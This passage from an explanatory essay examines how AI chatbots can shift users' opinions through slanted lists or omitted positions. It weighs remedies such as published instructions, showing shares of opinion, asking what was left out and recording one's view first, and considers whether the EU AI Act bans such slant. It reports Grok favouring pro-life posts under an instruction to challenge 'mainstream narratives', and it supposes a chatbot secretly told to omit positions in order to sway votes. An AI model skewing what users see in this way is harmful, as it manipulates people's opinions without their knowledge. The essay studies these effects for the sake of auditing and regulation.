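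Publishing a model's instructions can also help auditors. The social media platform X has released the instructions for a feature in which Grok explains users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues applied them to 78 posts about abortion and found that Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced this to an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". A user who saw one explanation at a time could hardly have noticed the pattern.

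Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how many people hold each view, which would give users better evidence about opinion than the list alone. Suppose a chatbot reports that 25% of Americans want a minimum wage of $12, 35% want $15 and 10% want $25. These shares add up to 70%, so an attentive reader could see that the other 30% want something else. The warning experiments did not test this remedy. It requires a poll that asks people to choose a wage, and the results could themselves sway users.

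Users can also ask the model what it left out. This is easy and addresses omissions directly, but the experiments on warnings don't show how well it works. A model that omitted a position because it was rare in its training text might omit it again. Fu and colleagues found that asking a small model for several perspectives produced much poorer coverage than training it to provide them. A more specific request, such as one for the lowest and highest wages in current bills, may work better because the user can check the answer.

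The evidence for writing down one's own view first is more relevant, but mixed. Naaman does this before turning to AI so that he knows the original idea was his own, according to Science News. Interviews by Bhat and colleagues support the habit, since suggestions could most easily steer people who hadn't finished thinking. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's overall opinion before the writing task because stating it might have committed them to it, which is the effect the remedy relies on.

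Recording an opinion first may reduce an AI's influence, but it didn't prevent it in two studies. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, everyone wrote a full paragraph first, and most still preferred the AI version. In the second Science Advances experiment, people had reported their opinions weeks earlier, and those opinions still shifted. Neither study compared people who recorded a view with people who didn't, so we can't tell whether recording it reduced the influence.

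A written record at least helps users notice a change, since they might not remember their earlier opinion without it. A user who writes down $13, reads the high list and then prefers $17 can ask herself why. She may have learned something about living costs, or she may find that she can't name a reason.

### Could EU law reach a slanted list?

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people they are interacting with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modeled their ineffective label on this rule. Article 5 bans some manipulation, but only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behavior must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

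An ordinary slanted list would probably fall outside the ban. If the slant came from training text, a regulator would struggle to show that anyone had used a manipulative technique on purpose. A changed opinion about the minimum wage would also be hard to classify as significant harm. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who examined other parts of the Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, likewise conclude that slanted edits to users' posts are still legal. A regulator would have a stronger case against a company that secretly told its chatbot to leave out certain positions in order to change how people voted, but would still have to prove the harm.
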